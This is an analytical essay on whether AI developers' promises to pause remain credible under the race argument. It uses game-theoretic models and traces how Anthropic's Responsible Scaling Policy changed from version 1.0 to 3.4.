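Anthropic wrote its prospectus for investors, who want to know whether the company will make money. Mills reports that Anthropic says its success depends largely on developing the best frontier models. Anthropic also warns that its models' capabilities may "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" matching safety measures.

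Mowshowitz further concludes from the document that Anthropic will go ahead with the outside evaluators but won't slow frontier development on its own. He also concludes that its business plan depends on "closing the loop", or having AI build better AI, because the company believes it would otherwise lose to its rivals. A month earlier, Amodei had given this process as one of his two reasons for slowing down and written that companies must pursue it "very carefully, if at all".

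A company can consistently think that everyone should approach self-improving AI slowly and that it can't be the only one doing so. Anthropic had already taken that position in its June 2026 report *When AI builds itself*. According to Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, Anthropic said there that it would pause only if its competitors at the frontier verifiably did the same. An investor who read the prospectus and Amodei's essay together could reasonably infer that Anthropic would lean towards continuing if its rivals refused to pause.

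Companies tend to exaggerate risks in prospectuses, since they may be sued later for leaving one out. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) also states that the company must balance investors' financial interests against the interests of the people its conduct affects, and against its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. Mowshowitz thinks the document as a whole understates how much Anthropic would give up for safety.

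Amodei's defence of Anthropic's record suggests that stopping would set the company back less than it might seem. He writes that Anthropic has at many points given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for the sake of its mission. If so, it has repeatedly lost ground and is still at the frontier. Kitson (2026), in *US AI restrictions could give Chinese competitors an edge*, reported that a US government export restriction had also made Anthropic halt for two weeks before it received limited permission to release a model called Mythos 5, and passed on the worry that such measures would help Chinese companies. Anthropic's revenue still grew by 45 percent over the third quarter, by Mowshowitz's figures, though he considers that disappointing.

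Two weeks is much shorter than the six months a missing safeguard might take, and the same delay may set a company back further as progress speeds up. If AI systems do most of the work of building their successors, a company three months behind could fall further behind. This is the best reason to think that stopping while rivals continue would be worse in future than it has been so far, though it applies much more to a long halt than to a short one.

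### Putting numbers on the argument

Made-up figures can show how the premises combine. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 5 percent if the careful developer leads and 15 percent if its rival does. The careful developer has a 50 percent chance of leading if it continues, and still has a 10 percent chance if it stops, perhaps because the rival has setbacks.

- If it continues, the total risk is 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 15 = 10 percent.
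- If it stops, the total risk is 0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × 15 = 14 percent.

Continuing raises the developer's chance of leading by 40 percentage points, and the two developers differ in risk by 10 points, so continuing is safer by 4 points (0.4 × 10). If either difference is zero, the argument gives the developer no reason to continue. Amodei says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. This fits the arithmetic, because it would then hardly matter who led.

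The figures so far leave out any effect the developer's choice has on how dangerous either company is. If continuing makes both companies hurry, they will have less time for testing and safeguards. If this multiplies both risks by 1.4, to 7 and 21 percent, the total risk from continuing is 14 percent, the same as from stopping. If the multiplier is any higher, stopping is safer.

Nobody knows the real multiplier, but Amodei believes that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could "greatly reduce the risk" if companies used it well. In this example, stopping is safer if the time gained lets the field cut its risk by more than about 29 percent, which is the same threshold as a multiplier of 1.4. But Amodei was writing about the whole industry slowing down, and one company's withdrawal would gain much less time.

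The threshold moves a good deal when the other assumptions change.

| Assumption | Risk if it continues, before any hurrying | Risk if it stops | Stopping is safer if hurrying multiplies risk by more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 10% | 14% | 1.40 |
| The careful developer's own risk is really 10%, not 5% | 12.5% | 14.5% | 1.16 |
| Continuing gives it only a 30% chance of leading | 12% | 14% | 1.17 |
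| It still has a 30% chance of leading after it stops | 10% | 12% | 1.20 |
| By continuing, it leads the rival to cut its risk from 15% to 11% | 8% | 14% | 1.75 |

The last row, the race to the top, makes the case for continuing much stronger. The second row shows how much the result depends on a developer's opinion of itself. According to *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026), Amodei has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10 and 25 percent. If someone so close to the subject can't narrow the overall figure further, developers probably can't be confident about a difference of 4 points.

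Suppose, using the same figures, that both companies believe they are the careful one. Each thinks its own risk is 5 percent and the other's is 15, but both are actually at 10, so it makes no difference to safety which of them leads. If racing multiplies the risk by 1.2, each company calculates a risk of 12 percent if it continues and 14 percent if it stops, so each continues, believing that this is safer. The true risks are 12 percent for continuing and 10 percent for stopping.

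The sums also assume the careful developer stays careful whatever it does. But its promise to stop applies when a model has crossed a threshold and the safeguards aren't ready. If it continues without them, its own risk might be 12 percent instead of 5. The total risk from continuing would then be 13.5 percent, only slightly lower than the 14 percent from stopping for good.

The developer could instead wait until the safeguards are ready and then continue, which is all that most safety frameworks require. If waiting reduces the developer's chance of leading from 50 to 40 percent but lowers its own risk to 5 percent, the total risk is 11 percent. Waiting remains the safest choice as long as the developer keeps more than a 15 percent chance of leading. But if the missing safeguards would only have cut its own risk from 6 to 5 percent, it would need to keep more than a 45 percent chance, and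 even a short delay might not be worth it.

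## What does the race argument do to a promise to stop?

Even when a developer is right that a less careful rival is a reason to keep going, saying so in public can make its promise to stop less credible.

Suppose a developer promises to stop at some threshold and names no exceptions, but also says that stopping alone would be a mistake if a less careful rival would then lead. Anyone who believes both statements will conclude that the promise lapses when such a rival is close behind. If they think there is an 80 percent chance that one will be when the developer reaches the threshold, they should put the chance of a stop at 20 percent or less. In Kydland and Prescott's flood plain example, people similarly build houses because they expect the government to build flood defenses once the houses are there, even if its stated policy is not to. The race argument also gives a rival that wants the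 developer to stop a reason to hide how close it is.

Some readers don't notice that a promise to stop has an exception for when rivals continue. In the online discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one contributor quoted a promise to delay a model "if needed" from an earlier piece on if-then commitments, and thought it would be "kinda weird" if this meant delaying only when other groups did too. But the piece also warned that careful developers might end up keeping their commitments "while irresponsible actors rush forward with dangerous AI". Its wording supports reading the promise as either unconditional or subject to an unwritten exception.

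### The excuse and the penalty

Suppose again that a developer would lose 50 by stopping and 60 by breaking its promise. It loses less by stopping, so it keeps the promise.

If the developer breaks its promise and says its rival forced it to, a share *q* of the audience may accept this excuse and impose no penalty. The total penalty then falls to 60(1 − *q*). The promise fails when this is below 50, which means *q* is more than one sixth. If half the audience accepts the excuse, the original penalty would have to be above 100 for the promise to hold.

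A close rival makes the excuse for breaking a promise to stop more convincing, and it also means the developer loses more by stopping. In an example where the full penalty for breaking the promise is 60, a developer whose nearest rival is two years behind might lose 20 by stopping, and only 5 percent of the audience might accept the excuse. That leaves a penalty of 57, well above the loss, so the promise holds. If the rival is two months behind, the developer might lose 50 by stopping, and 40 percent might accept the excuse. That leaves a penalty of 36, which is less than the loss, so the promise fails.

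People can accept the race argument without excusing the broken promise. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post in Mowshowitz's newsletter, includes the view that Anthropic's original policy was "obviously unworkable" and that the company was right to abandon it, but that "if you break promises you should be held accountable". Somebody with this view agrees with the developer's decision but would still punish it, so they don't count towards *q*. The same passage also suggests that a developer that did stop because of an old promise might look as if it had sabotaged itself and now wanted to hold others back. If enough people saw it that way, keeping the promise would damage the developer's reputation too.

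### Careful and careless developers sound alike

Making the race argument requires no sacrifice, so it can't separate careful developers from careless ones in the way that education separates workers in Spence's model. A company that publishes long reports on catastrophic risk can use the same words as an investor who expects AI to save the world. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) lists some of the people who have made versions of the argument, including Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist who wrote *Why AI Will Save the World*, and Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who thought an international safety treaty "fanciful" (quoted in *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*).

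The race argument also makes a broken promise weaker evidence that a developer is careless. Suppose people initially think a developer is equally likely to be careful or careless. If careful developers break a promise to stop 10 percent of the time and careless ones 90 percent, a breach should lower people's estimate of the chance that this developer is careful to 10 percent. But if careful developers accept the race argument and break the promise 60 percent of the time, a breach should lower that estimate only to 40 percent. People then have less reason to punish the breach, so *q* goes up as well.

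Calls for everybody to slow down are ambiguous for a similar reason. A developer in the lead would like its rivals to slow down whether it worried about safety or only wanted to stay ahead. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, reported that Altman and Elon Musk had responded favourably to Amodei's call in September, but pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race at the time.

### Two games

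A commitment whose content or force varies with what rivals do might avoid some of these problems. That depends on what the developer would do if its rival held back.

In a hypothetical game, two developers each choose whether to restrain themselves or race. Each gets 3 if both restrain themselves, 1 if both race, and 0 if it restrains itself while the other races. The table shows one developer's payoffs, with two possible values for racing alone.

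| What the developer does | If the rival restrains | If the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Restrains | 3 | 0 |
| Races (prisoner's dilemma) | 4 | 1 |
| Races (assurance game) | 2 | 1 |

If a developer gets 4 by racing alone, racing is better by 1 whatever the rival does. Both developers therefore race and get 1 each when they could have had 3, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma. If racing alone yields only 2, perhaps because the racer would suffer from any disaster it caused, each developer does best by doing what the other does. Game theorists call this an assurance game or stag hunt. If the rival holds back with probability *p*, restraint yields 3*p* on average and racing yields 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Restraint is therefore at least as good as racing when *p* is at least one half.

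Suppose each developer promises to restrain itself if the other does. In the assurance game, a developer that expects its rival to keep this promise wants to keep its own, so the promise needs no penalty behind it. In the prisoner's dilemma, a developer gains 1 by cheating when its rival keeps the promise, so neither should believe the other unless something else backs the promise.

That extra could be a penalty for racing while the rival holds back. Any penalty above 1 would be enough, and a penalty of exactly 2 turns the prisoner's dilemma in the table into the assurance game. A developer couldn't avoid the penalty by claiming it was forced to race if outsiders could see that the rival was holding back.

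Repetition can have the same effect. If each developer restrains itself until the other races, and then races in every later round, restraint is worthwhile in the prisoner's dilemma as long as there is at least a one in three chance of another round after each round. A developer that thinks the next model will decide everything believes there probably won't be another round, so its promise is weaker.

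Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all worked at OpenAI, set out the general version of this calculation in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). They assumed that coming first brings at least a moderate advantage. For much of the analysis they also assumed that companies care only about profit, though they didn't find this plausible. They identified five things that make a company more willing to develop AI responsibly: more trust that others will, a bigger gain if everyone does, a smaller loss from doing so alone, a smaller gain from cheating, and a bigger loss if nobody does.

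In the assurance game above, trust is *p* and the other four factors are the payoffs. Changing any one of the payoffs can lower the trust that restraint requires. The required trust falls from one half to one third if the payoff for mutual restraint rises from 3 to 4, the payoff for restraining alone rises from 0 to 0.5, the payoff for racing alone falls from 2 to 1, or the payoff for mutual racing falls from 1 to 0.5. A government that wanted developers to hold back could work on whichever payoff was easiest to change. Askell and colleagues also thought that close competition makes cooperation harder, because a company has more to gain by cheating when a small advantage would put it in front.

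### Which game are developers in?

Some evidence suggests that leading developers see the situation as an assurance game. Fudenberg and Koh's earlier paper quotes an exchange at the World Economic Forum in January 2026, where someone asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. "I think so," he said. Amodei agreed that he would prefer that, but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get.

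These answers are easy to give, however, even for a developer that wouldn't pause. A developer in a prisoner's dilemma gains most when its rivals pause and it doesn't, so it too would like them to think that it would pause if they did. A developer that is sure its rivals will never pause can offer to join them without expecting to have to do so.

The danger of a race also affects what kind of game the developers are playing. In the game that *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes, two players get 2 each per round if both develop unsafely, but only 1 each if both develop safely. Without any risk of disaster, they would be right to race. But unsafe development builds up a risk of losing everything. Over the whole race, two safe players can expect 59 each, and two unsafe players can expect 68 each multiplied by their chance of escaping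 disaster. So if the risk of disaster is above about 13 percent, both would do better to be safe, even though unsafe development still yields more in every round. A developer that publicly estimates a much higher risk than this while racing is probably either in a dilemma it can't escape alone or expecting somebody else to bear most of the loss.

Researchers who study states have moved in the same direction. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) describes a shift from treating the race as a prisoner's dilemma to treating it as a trust dilemma, also called an assurance game. It models two states that each choose whether to race towards superintelligence or pause, depending partly on the gap between them. A frontrunner may be able to pause from a position of strength, while a state that is behind is tempted to cut corners to catch up. This gives the leader more room to pause first than the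 race argument usually allows.

### A threat or a prediction

In the assurance game, a developer that calls its rival unrestrained can bring about the race it says it fears. Suppose the developer thinks its rival is 70 percent likely to hold back, which makes restraint worth 2.1 and racing 1.7. It then tells investors, staff and the government that the rival will never hold back. If the developer believes its own claim, *p* is close to zero and its best choice is to race. The rival can work that out, so it races too, which makes the developer's claim look correct. Askell and colleagues warn about vicious cycles of this kind, in which one company shows that it trusts another less, and the other should then trust it less in return.

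Amodei wrote in a September essay that not building AI either deprives people of its benefits or "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers". Here he assumes that the rival will build AI regardless of what others do, although most of the essay is about getting companies to slow down together.

A developer could instead say that it will race if its rival does and hold back if its rival does. This threat gives the rival a reason to hold back, because the rival's choice decides whether there is a race. Predicting that the rival will race whatever happens gives it no such reason.

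Fudenberg and Koh use a formal model (2026) to show how the threat can work. Two profit-seeking firms choose how fast to develop AI while safety research advances at a steady, slower rate. If the leading firm gets ahead of safety, both face a risk of disaster, which may grow as the gap widens. "Pacing" means going no faster than safety allows. Unless the risk is very high, the firms can pace together permanently if, and only if, both are better off than they would be racing together. Each firm paces as long as the other does, and races for good if the other breaks away.

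How dangerous racing must be for firms to sustain pacing depends on the profits at stake. Suppose safety advances at half the top speed of development, a firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate of 2, and its rival's progress lowers them at a rate of 1. If racing is only mildly dangerous, with what the paper calls an effective hazard below 0.5, the firms can't sustain pacing. Above 1, a firm would rather slow down for a while even if its rival never did, so endless racing is no longer stable. Between 0.5 and 1, pacing and racing are both stable, and the outcome depends on what each firm expects of the other.

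At a hazard of 0.9, for example, two firms that start level with each other and with safety get 0.40 by pacing together and 0.34 by racing, relative to their initial profits. But in a variant where one firm has a small lead, that firm does slightly better by racing at once (0.3448) than by slowing down when its rival never does (0.3396). So a firm that wrongly believes its rival will never slow down gives up the much larger gain from pacing together to avoid a loss of about 1.5 percent.

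These results assume that safety hasn't already fallen too far behind. If it has, the leading firm races forever even when the risk is high, because waiting for safety to catch up would mean giving up too much growth while existing models, on this account, kept creating a risk of disaster. A developer that waits too long to make a conditional promise may therefore no longer want to keep it.

### Can each see what the other is doing?

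If a developer's commitment depends on what its rival does, somebody has to check whether the rival is holding back, and the rival's public products mostly don't show this. Fudenberg and Koh add a fixed delay between developing a model and deploying it, during which only its developer knows about it. A firm that secretly speeds up then has a lead by the time its rival notices, and keeps it even if the rival races in response. At intermediate levels of risk, both firms can hold back only if the delay is short enough. The paper suggests that an outside evaluator working inside the company, such as the research organisation METR, could shorten or remove the delay. Both firms racing remains a stable outcome whatever the delay, so better monitoring can make restraint possible but doesn't guarantee it.

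Monitoring can do harm when trust is low. In *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), each firm decides when to stop development for good, and fears that its rival might be a "crazy type" that never stops. In the paper's main example, stopping together is worth 10, racing forever about 1.2, and stopping beside a rival that never stops about 0.7. Suppose news of a stop takes two units of time to arrive on average. If each firm thinks there is less than about a 9 percent chance that the other is rational, every equilibrium (a pair of strategies that neither firm would change alone) ends in disaster. Between about 9 and 17 percent, the firms might stop immediately or race to disaster. Above about 17 percent, an endless race between two rational firms becomes unlikely, and less likely as trust grows.

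If the chance is 8 percent, the firms can stop together when news takes longer than about 2.3 units of time to arrive. When the delay is between about 0.6 and 2.3, each firm prefers to keep racing until it sees that the other has stopped, so neither stops. Below about 0.6, stopping is possible again, because a firm that stops first can count on a rational rival to follow quickly. Verification that only partly shortens the delay could therefore be worse than none, though only within a narrow range of distrust.

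In this example, a firm needs little trust in its rival to stop first, because stopping together is worth so much more than racing. Even a firm that saw only a one-in-five chance that its rival was rational would do better by stopping first than by racing forever. These figures illustrate the model and aren't estimates of real companies. But they show that a developer that would lose nearly everything in a disaster can't justify racing just by doubting its rival. It has to be quite confident that the rival won't stop.

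A developer's promise to hold back only if its rivals do is less likely to take effect the more rivals it covers. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* counts eleven other companies that have adopted safety frameworks like Anthropic's. If each were independently 90 percent likely to hold back, the chance that all eleven would is about 31 percent. If the promise covered only two rivals, the chance would be 81 percent. A workable commitment would therefore have to name the few developers close enough in the race to matter.

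*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) reaches a related result by a different method. It models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Splitting the same resources among more firms shifts spending towards speed and raises the risk of catastrophe if AGI arrives. Above a critical market size, firms race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. The paper finds that commitment devices can improve outcomes in some environments.

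### What hostility adds

An early model of an AI race helps explain how describing a rival as a menace can make everyone less careful, though the model contains no promises. In *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus *s*, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures enmity. When *e* is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

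If the teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, each chooses a safety level of *s* = *μ*/(*en*), or complete safety if that exceeds 1. With *μ* = 1, two teams at the maximum enmity of 1 each choose a safety level of 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50 percent. With five teams it is 80 percent. Still with *μ* = 1, two teams with an enmity of 0.5 both choose complete safety, and the risk disappears.

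A developer that tells its staff and its government that a rival's victory would be a catastrophe is in effect arguing for a high *e*. It may be right about that rival, but if each side comes to believe this of the other, both will accept more danger to win.

Armstrong and colleagues also found that information can make a race more dangerous. When two teams with maximum enmity know each other's capabilities, the chance of disaster in this example rises from 50 to 67 percent, because a leader with a close rival cuts safety to stay in front. This is weak evidence against verification, since the teams in this model choose once and can't respond to each other. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, seeing a rival's capability is useful because a firm can respond if the rival speeds up. Developers that want a rival-dependent commitment to work should therefore share evidence of their restraint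 quickly enough for others to act on it, because learning only that a rival is close might make those others hurry.

None of these models fully tests the race argument, because they mostly assume that the developers are equally careful. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), for example, assumes two equal players who learn about safety at the same rate, and leaves unequal investment in safety to later work. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, safety research advances at the same rate whatever the firms do. If a real developer improved everyone's safety by staying at the frontier, it would have a reason to continue that the firms in these models lack. The models are better evidence about how expectations sustain a race than about whether a particular company should leave it.

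### The case for a frank escape clause

A developer that accepts the race argument could leave that argument out of its promise to stop, or it could state exactly what a rival would have to do to release it from the promise. The promise with a stated exception may restrain the developer more, even though it looks weaker.

Suppose a developer has made an absolute promise to stop if a model proves dangerous, and that when one does, there is a 60 percent chance that a careless rival is close. Stopping would lose the developer 50 even without such a rival, because customers are waiting. The penalty for breaking the promise is 60 if nobody accepts an excuse. Outsiders can't easily tell how close rivals are. If 30 percent of outsiders accept the excuse that a rival is close whenever the developer offers it, the penalty falls to 42. This is less than the developer would lose by stopping, so it breaks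 the promise every time.

The result changes if the promise has an escape clause with a visible trigger, a careless rival's release of a more capable model. When the trigger hasn't been met, nobody has reason to accept the race as an excuse, so the penalty returns to 60 and the developer stops. The clause lets the developer continue in the 60 percent of cases where the trigger has been met, but it would have continued in those cases under an absolute promise too. The promise with the clause therefore stops the developer 40 percent of the time, compared with never for the absolute promise.

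This comparison assumes that the absolute promise has already failed. If fewer than one sixth of the audience would accept the excuse, the absolute promise would hold every time, and adding the clause would give up more than half its effect. An absolute promise that a rival believed would also be very useful in the assurance game, where the rival's best reply is to hold back too, but in the prisoner's dilemma the rival would take advantage of it. So an escape clause makes most sense for a developer that people already expect to break an absolute promise, which is probably true of one that has made the race argument often enough.

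A promise to stop also has to specify what happens when the developer doesn't know what its rival is doing. An escape clause normally leaves the developer bound until there is evidence that a rival is racing. Anthropic has adopted "competitor-contingent commitments" that instead apply when it can be confident about what other relevant developers are doing. If neither of two developers knows what the other is doing, escape clauses leave both holding back. Commitments that require confidence about the other let both continue, even if each would have stopped had it known that the other was willing to.

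## What did Anthropic promise, and what did it change?

Anthropic's first promise to stop did not depend on what the company knew about its rivals. In version 1.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2023) pledged to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if it could build models faster than it could meet the safety requirements for them. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a response to the British government's support for such policies, Anthropic called this pledge perhaps the policy's "most notable aspect" and said it was adopting the policy "unilaterally".

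Anthropic has revised the policy eight times since. Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July 2026, and the company still listed it as current on 2 December.

### A pause that rivals could not excuse

Anthropic sorted AI models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely modeled on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous germs. It put Claude 2, its model at the time, at ASL-2, the level for models that show early signs of dangerous abilities but don't yet pose a risk of catastrophe. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse or showed early signs of being able to copy itself without human help. Before training such a model, Anthropic had to make its weights hard for criminals and terrorists to steal. Before letting anyone use the model, Anthropic also had to have experts attack its safeguards and fail to get dangerous help from it.

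To avoid passing a level by accident, Anthropic planned to test its models at least every three months, and again whenever their effective compute grew fourfold. Effective compute is the computing power used to train a model, adjusted for better training methods. Anthropic aimed to have each test trigger at about a sixth of the effective compute at which the danger would begin. A model that fell just short of the trigger at one test would then have about two thirds of the dangerous amount by the next.

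If a test triggered before the safeguards were ready, Anthropic would pause training and check whether the test had been too cautious. If the danger was real, it would not resume until it had defined the next level and secured the weights to that standard. If the model had already exceeded that level, the company would lock down the weights and decide whether to delete them.

Anthropic also promised to "manage our plans and finances to support a pause". A company that has done this loses less by stopping, so its promise to stop is easier to believe. The governance commitments in version 3.4 include no equivalent.

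Rivals came up in two places, one of them a footnote about how to measure danger. Anthropic would compare its models with a world that had no other advanced AI. It could lower a model's safety level if, for example, defences against biological attack improved, but not on the grounds that other companies' language models were just as dangerous. The fact that those models posed a danger, Anthropic wrote, "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to".

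The other was an escape clause. Anthropic said it could envisage "a substantial loosening of these restrictions" if a clearly bad actor, such as a rogue state, were building AI so recklessly that it would probably cause an imminent global catastrophe, and AI could help to stop it. The company would act only after consulting governments, and would publish its reasons as far as possible. These requirements made the clause hard to use, and its conditions were narrow enough that an American competitor with somewhat weaker safeguards would not have met them.

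Anthropic's board had to approve any change to the policy, after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees elect most of the board. So everyone who could release Anthropic from its promise was connected with Anthropic.

| Version | In force from | Main change to Anthropic's promises |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | Promises to pause training or delay release if safeguards fall behind |
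| 2.0 | October 2024 | Keeps that promise, with more discretion over how to test models |
| 2.1 | March 2025 | Drops the promise to define the next level's tests in advance |
| 2.2 | May 2025 | Exempts more insiders from the list of thieves that ASL-3 security must stop |
| 3.0 | February 2026 | Makes promises to delay depend on rivals |
| 3.1 | April 2026 | Adds that Anthropic would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases |
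| 3.2 | April 2026 | Lets the Trust request outside reviews and approve the reviewers |
| 3.3 | May 2026 | Redefines the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons |
| 3.4 | July 2026 | Makes the threshold for automated AI research harder to meet |

### Looser rules before the rewrite

In version 2.0, Anthropic repeated its commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards, but changed how it would decide whether a model was dangerous. Staff now had to make a case that the model was far enough below each threshold, rather than run tests that the board had approved in advance. Anthropic argued that its best tests changed too often to be approved in advance, and that fixed tests could miss new dangers or be too cautious.

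Anthropic also included a version of the race argument in a footnote to its 2024 policy. It said it might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a threshold without equivalent ones, because Anthropic's own contribution to the danger would then be small. In that case, it would acknowledge how dangerous AI had become overall and press the American government to act. This exception was much wider than the one for rogue states, but until Anthropic invoked it, the main rule still applied.

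At the same time, Anthropic admitted to four lapses in the policy's first year. For example, it had finished one round of tests three days late and had run others without some basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. It judged that none of the lapses had made its models much less safe. Outsiders would not have noticed a three-day delay, so the admission counts in Anthropic's favour. But the company also concluded that its policy needed more flexibility, and it lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six. It said the shorter interval had led to rushed tests, which may be true. An outside regulator could have reached the same conclusion, but Anthropic would have had to persuade it.

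In March 2025, version 2.1 removed a more important safeguard. Anthropic had originally promised to define ASL-4, with tests for it, before training any ASL-3 model, so it would always know the next set of rules before it could need them. It said it withdrew the promise because dangerous capabilities do not arrive in neat levels and it would do better to review all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards.

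That is a sensible point about levels, but the old rule also forced Anthropic to make a hard decision at a fixed time. Two months later, Anthropic switched on ASL-3 safeguards without having worked out what ASL-4 would require. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes the capabilities that would call for ASL-4 and promises "more information about what those entail in a future update". Anthropic still committed to describing the safeguards before it trained or deployed a model that needed them, but it had replaced the whole system by the time any model did.

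Version 2.2 took effect on 14 May 2025, days before Anthropic activated ASL-3. Its only change was to a footnote on which thieves the ASL-3 security standard had to stop. Anthropic had previously excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning employees secretly working for a government. It now excluded all state-compromised insiders and all sophisticated ones. It defined a sophisticated insider as anyone who had, or could request, access to systems that process model weights, so the standard no longer covered the employees best placed to steal the weights.

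Anthropic's reason was that, at this level, it was mainly worried about many people with little training getting help with biological weapons, and a jailbreak that worked for everyone was a more likely cause than a theft. Few employees could steal a model in any case. The argument is plausible, and the original standard may well have been stricter than the danger justified.

Anthropic changed the condition just before it would have had to meet it. That timing still makes it hard to tell whether the company had learned something new about the danger or had found that it couldn't meet its own standard. Kydland and Prescott drew this distinction, but to apply it here, an outsider would have needed to know how far along the security work was.

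Version 2.2 kept the promise to stop but softened it somewhat. If ASL-3 safeguards weren't ready, Anthropic could use quicker substitutes that gave the same assurance. If those were impossible too, it would withdraw the model from customers or delete the weights, depending on which safeguard was missing. It would also pause training any model at least as capable until the ASL-3 security was in place.

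### The rewrite of February 2026

Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026 and replaced nearly all of the previous version. Anthropic now lists in one column what it plans to do regardless of what its rivals do, and in another what it thinks every frontier developer should do. It says it can't commit to following the second column if other developers don't.

The difference between the columns is largest for AI that can automate AI research. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the industry column calls for a strong argument that no user or thief, even one backed by a leading state, would become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. It also calls for controls that even the developer's chief executive could not get round. Anthropic's own column contains ambitious security research, comprehensive records of its AI development, tests of its models' behaviour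 and public reports on the progress of this work. These measures are useful, but Anthropic could carry them all out and still have a model that a foreign intelligence service could steal.

Anthropic explained the change with the race argument, which it called a collective action problem, but it also gave three reasons that had less to do with rivals. Tests had turned out to be ambiguous, so the company could rarely prove to others that a model had crossed a threshold. Governments had moved slowly and become more interested in competitiveness than in safety. The higher levels might also require security that no company could achieve alone. RAND, an American research organisation that ranks protection for model weights on a five-step scale, has said that the top step is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

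Anthropic says it also considered defining the ASL-4 and ASL-5 safeguards loosely enough to meet them easily. It decided that this would have betrayed the policy's purpose and that it was better to admit the problem openly. Outsiders are certainly better off when a company openly weakens a commitment than when it keeps one that sounds strict but restrains nobody. But Anthropic could also have kept its rule and paused if it reached a level whose safeguards it couldn't build.

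Instead of fixed safeguards, Anthropic now publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap of goals and grades its own progress. It says it will try not to make a goal easier just because it can't reach it. So far some of the goals have worked as intended. By April 2026 the company had launched its planned security research projects. It had also set a target of becoming better at finding jailbreaks than all the participants in its public reward scheme combined, but had only "moderate confidence" of doing so by January 2027. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it completed that goal on 6 October 2026. These goals take money and staff, but none would have made Anthropic hold back a model while a rival released one.

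Anthropic also has to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. The report must set out how dangerous its models are with safeguards in place, whether it has crossed any of the thresholds, and whether it meets its own recommendations for the industry. It must also explain why the benefits justify the remaining risk. This helps outsiders because they can see the reasoning and object to it, whereas the earlier policies mostly produced a judgment of whether a model was below a threshold.

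Later versions changed who sees these reports. In April, the Trust gained the power to ask for an outside review. In July, Anthropic stopped sharing the full text with all staff with ordinary clearance and promised instead to share it with at least 200 employees. It was also now required to disclose each redaction in the public version, which it said it had already been doing.

### When Anthropic would still delay

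Anthropic retained some of its promises to delay in an appendix on competitors. These promises cover only "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines as those that cross its threshold for automating AI research. They would not cover a model that could help a well-funded team design a new biological weapon but didn't speed up AI research enough to cross that threshold. In version 2.2, the ability to help a state's weapons programme in this way was one of the capabilities that called for ASL-4.

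In the first case, Anthropic has a highly capable model, or will soon, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It promises to delay development and deployment until it has a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. But this promise lasts only while Anthropic believes it has a significant lead, so it doesn't commit Anthropic to falling behind. If Anthropic were eight months ahead, needed a year to build the safeguards and considered any lead under three months insignificant, it would wait about five months. After that, it could continue without the safeguards.

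A different promise applies if Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk. Anthropic will then match or exceed those competitors' overall protections, and will delay as long as it needs to. Because the condition covers every such competitor, one careless company near the front would release Anthropic from the promise, though most of the eleven other companies that GovAI counted are probably too far behind to be relevant.

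The appendix also covers the case where a competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at the same cost or less. Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but "will not necessarily delay" its work in the meantime. This might still spread good practice, because a company has least reason to refuse safeguards that are cheap to copy.

| What Anthropic knows about its competitors | What it promises for a highly capable model |
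|---|---|
| Clear evidence that none will soon have one | Delay until it can show that the risk is contained, or until its lead is no longer significant |
| Strong evidence that all those with one, or close to one, have contained the risk | Delay until its own protections are at least as good |
| A close competitor has weak safeguards | No promise to delay |
| Too little evidence to tell | No fixed promise; Anthropic will use its best judgement |

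The third row is the situation in the race argument. A promise would be most useful to the public here, because two companies could be building dangerous systems at once. Anthropic left this situation out of version 3.0.

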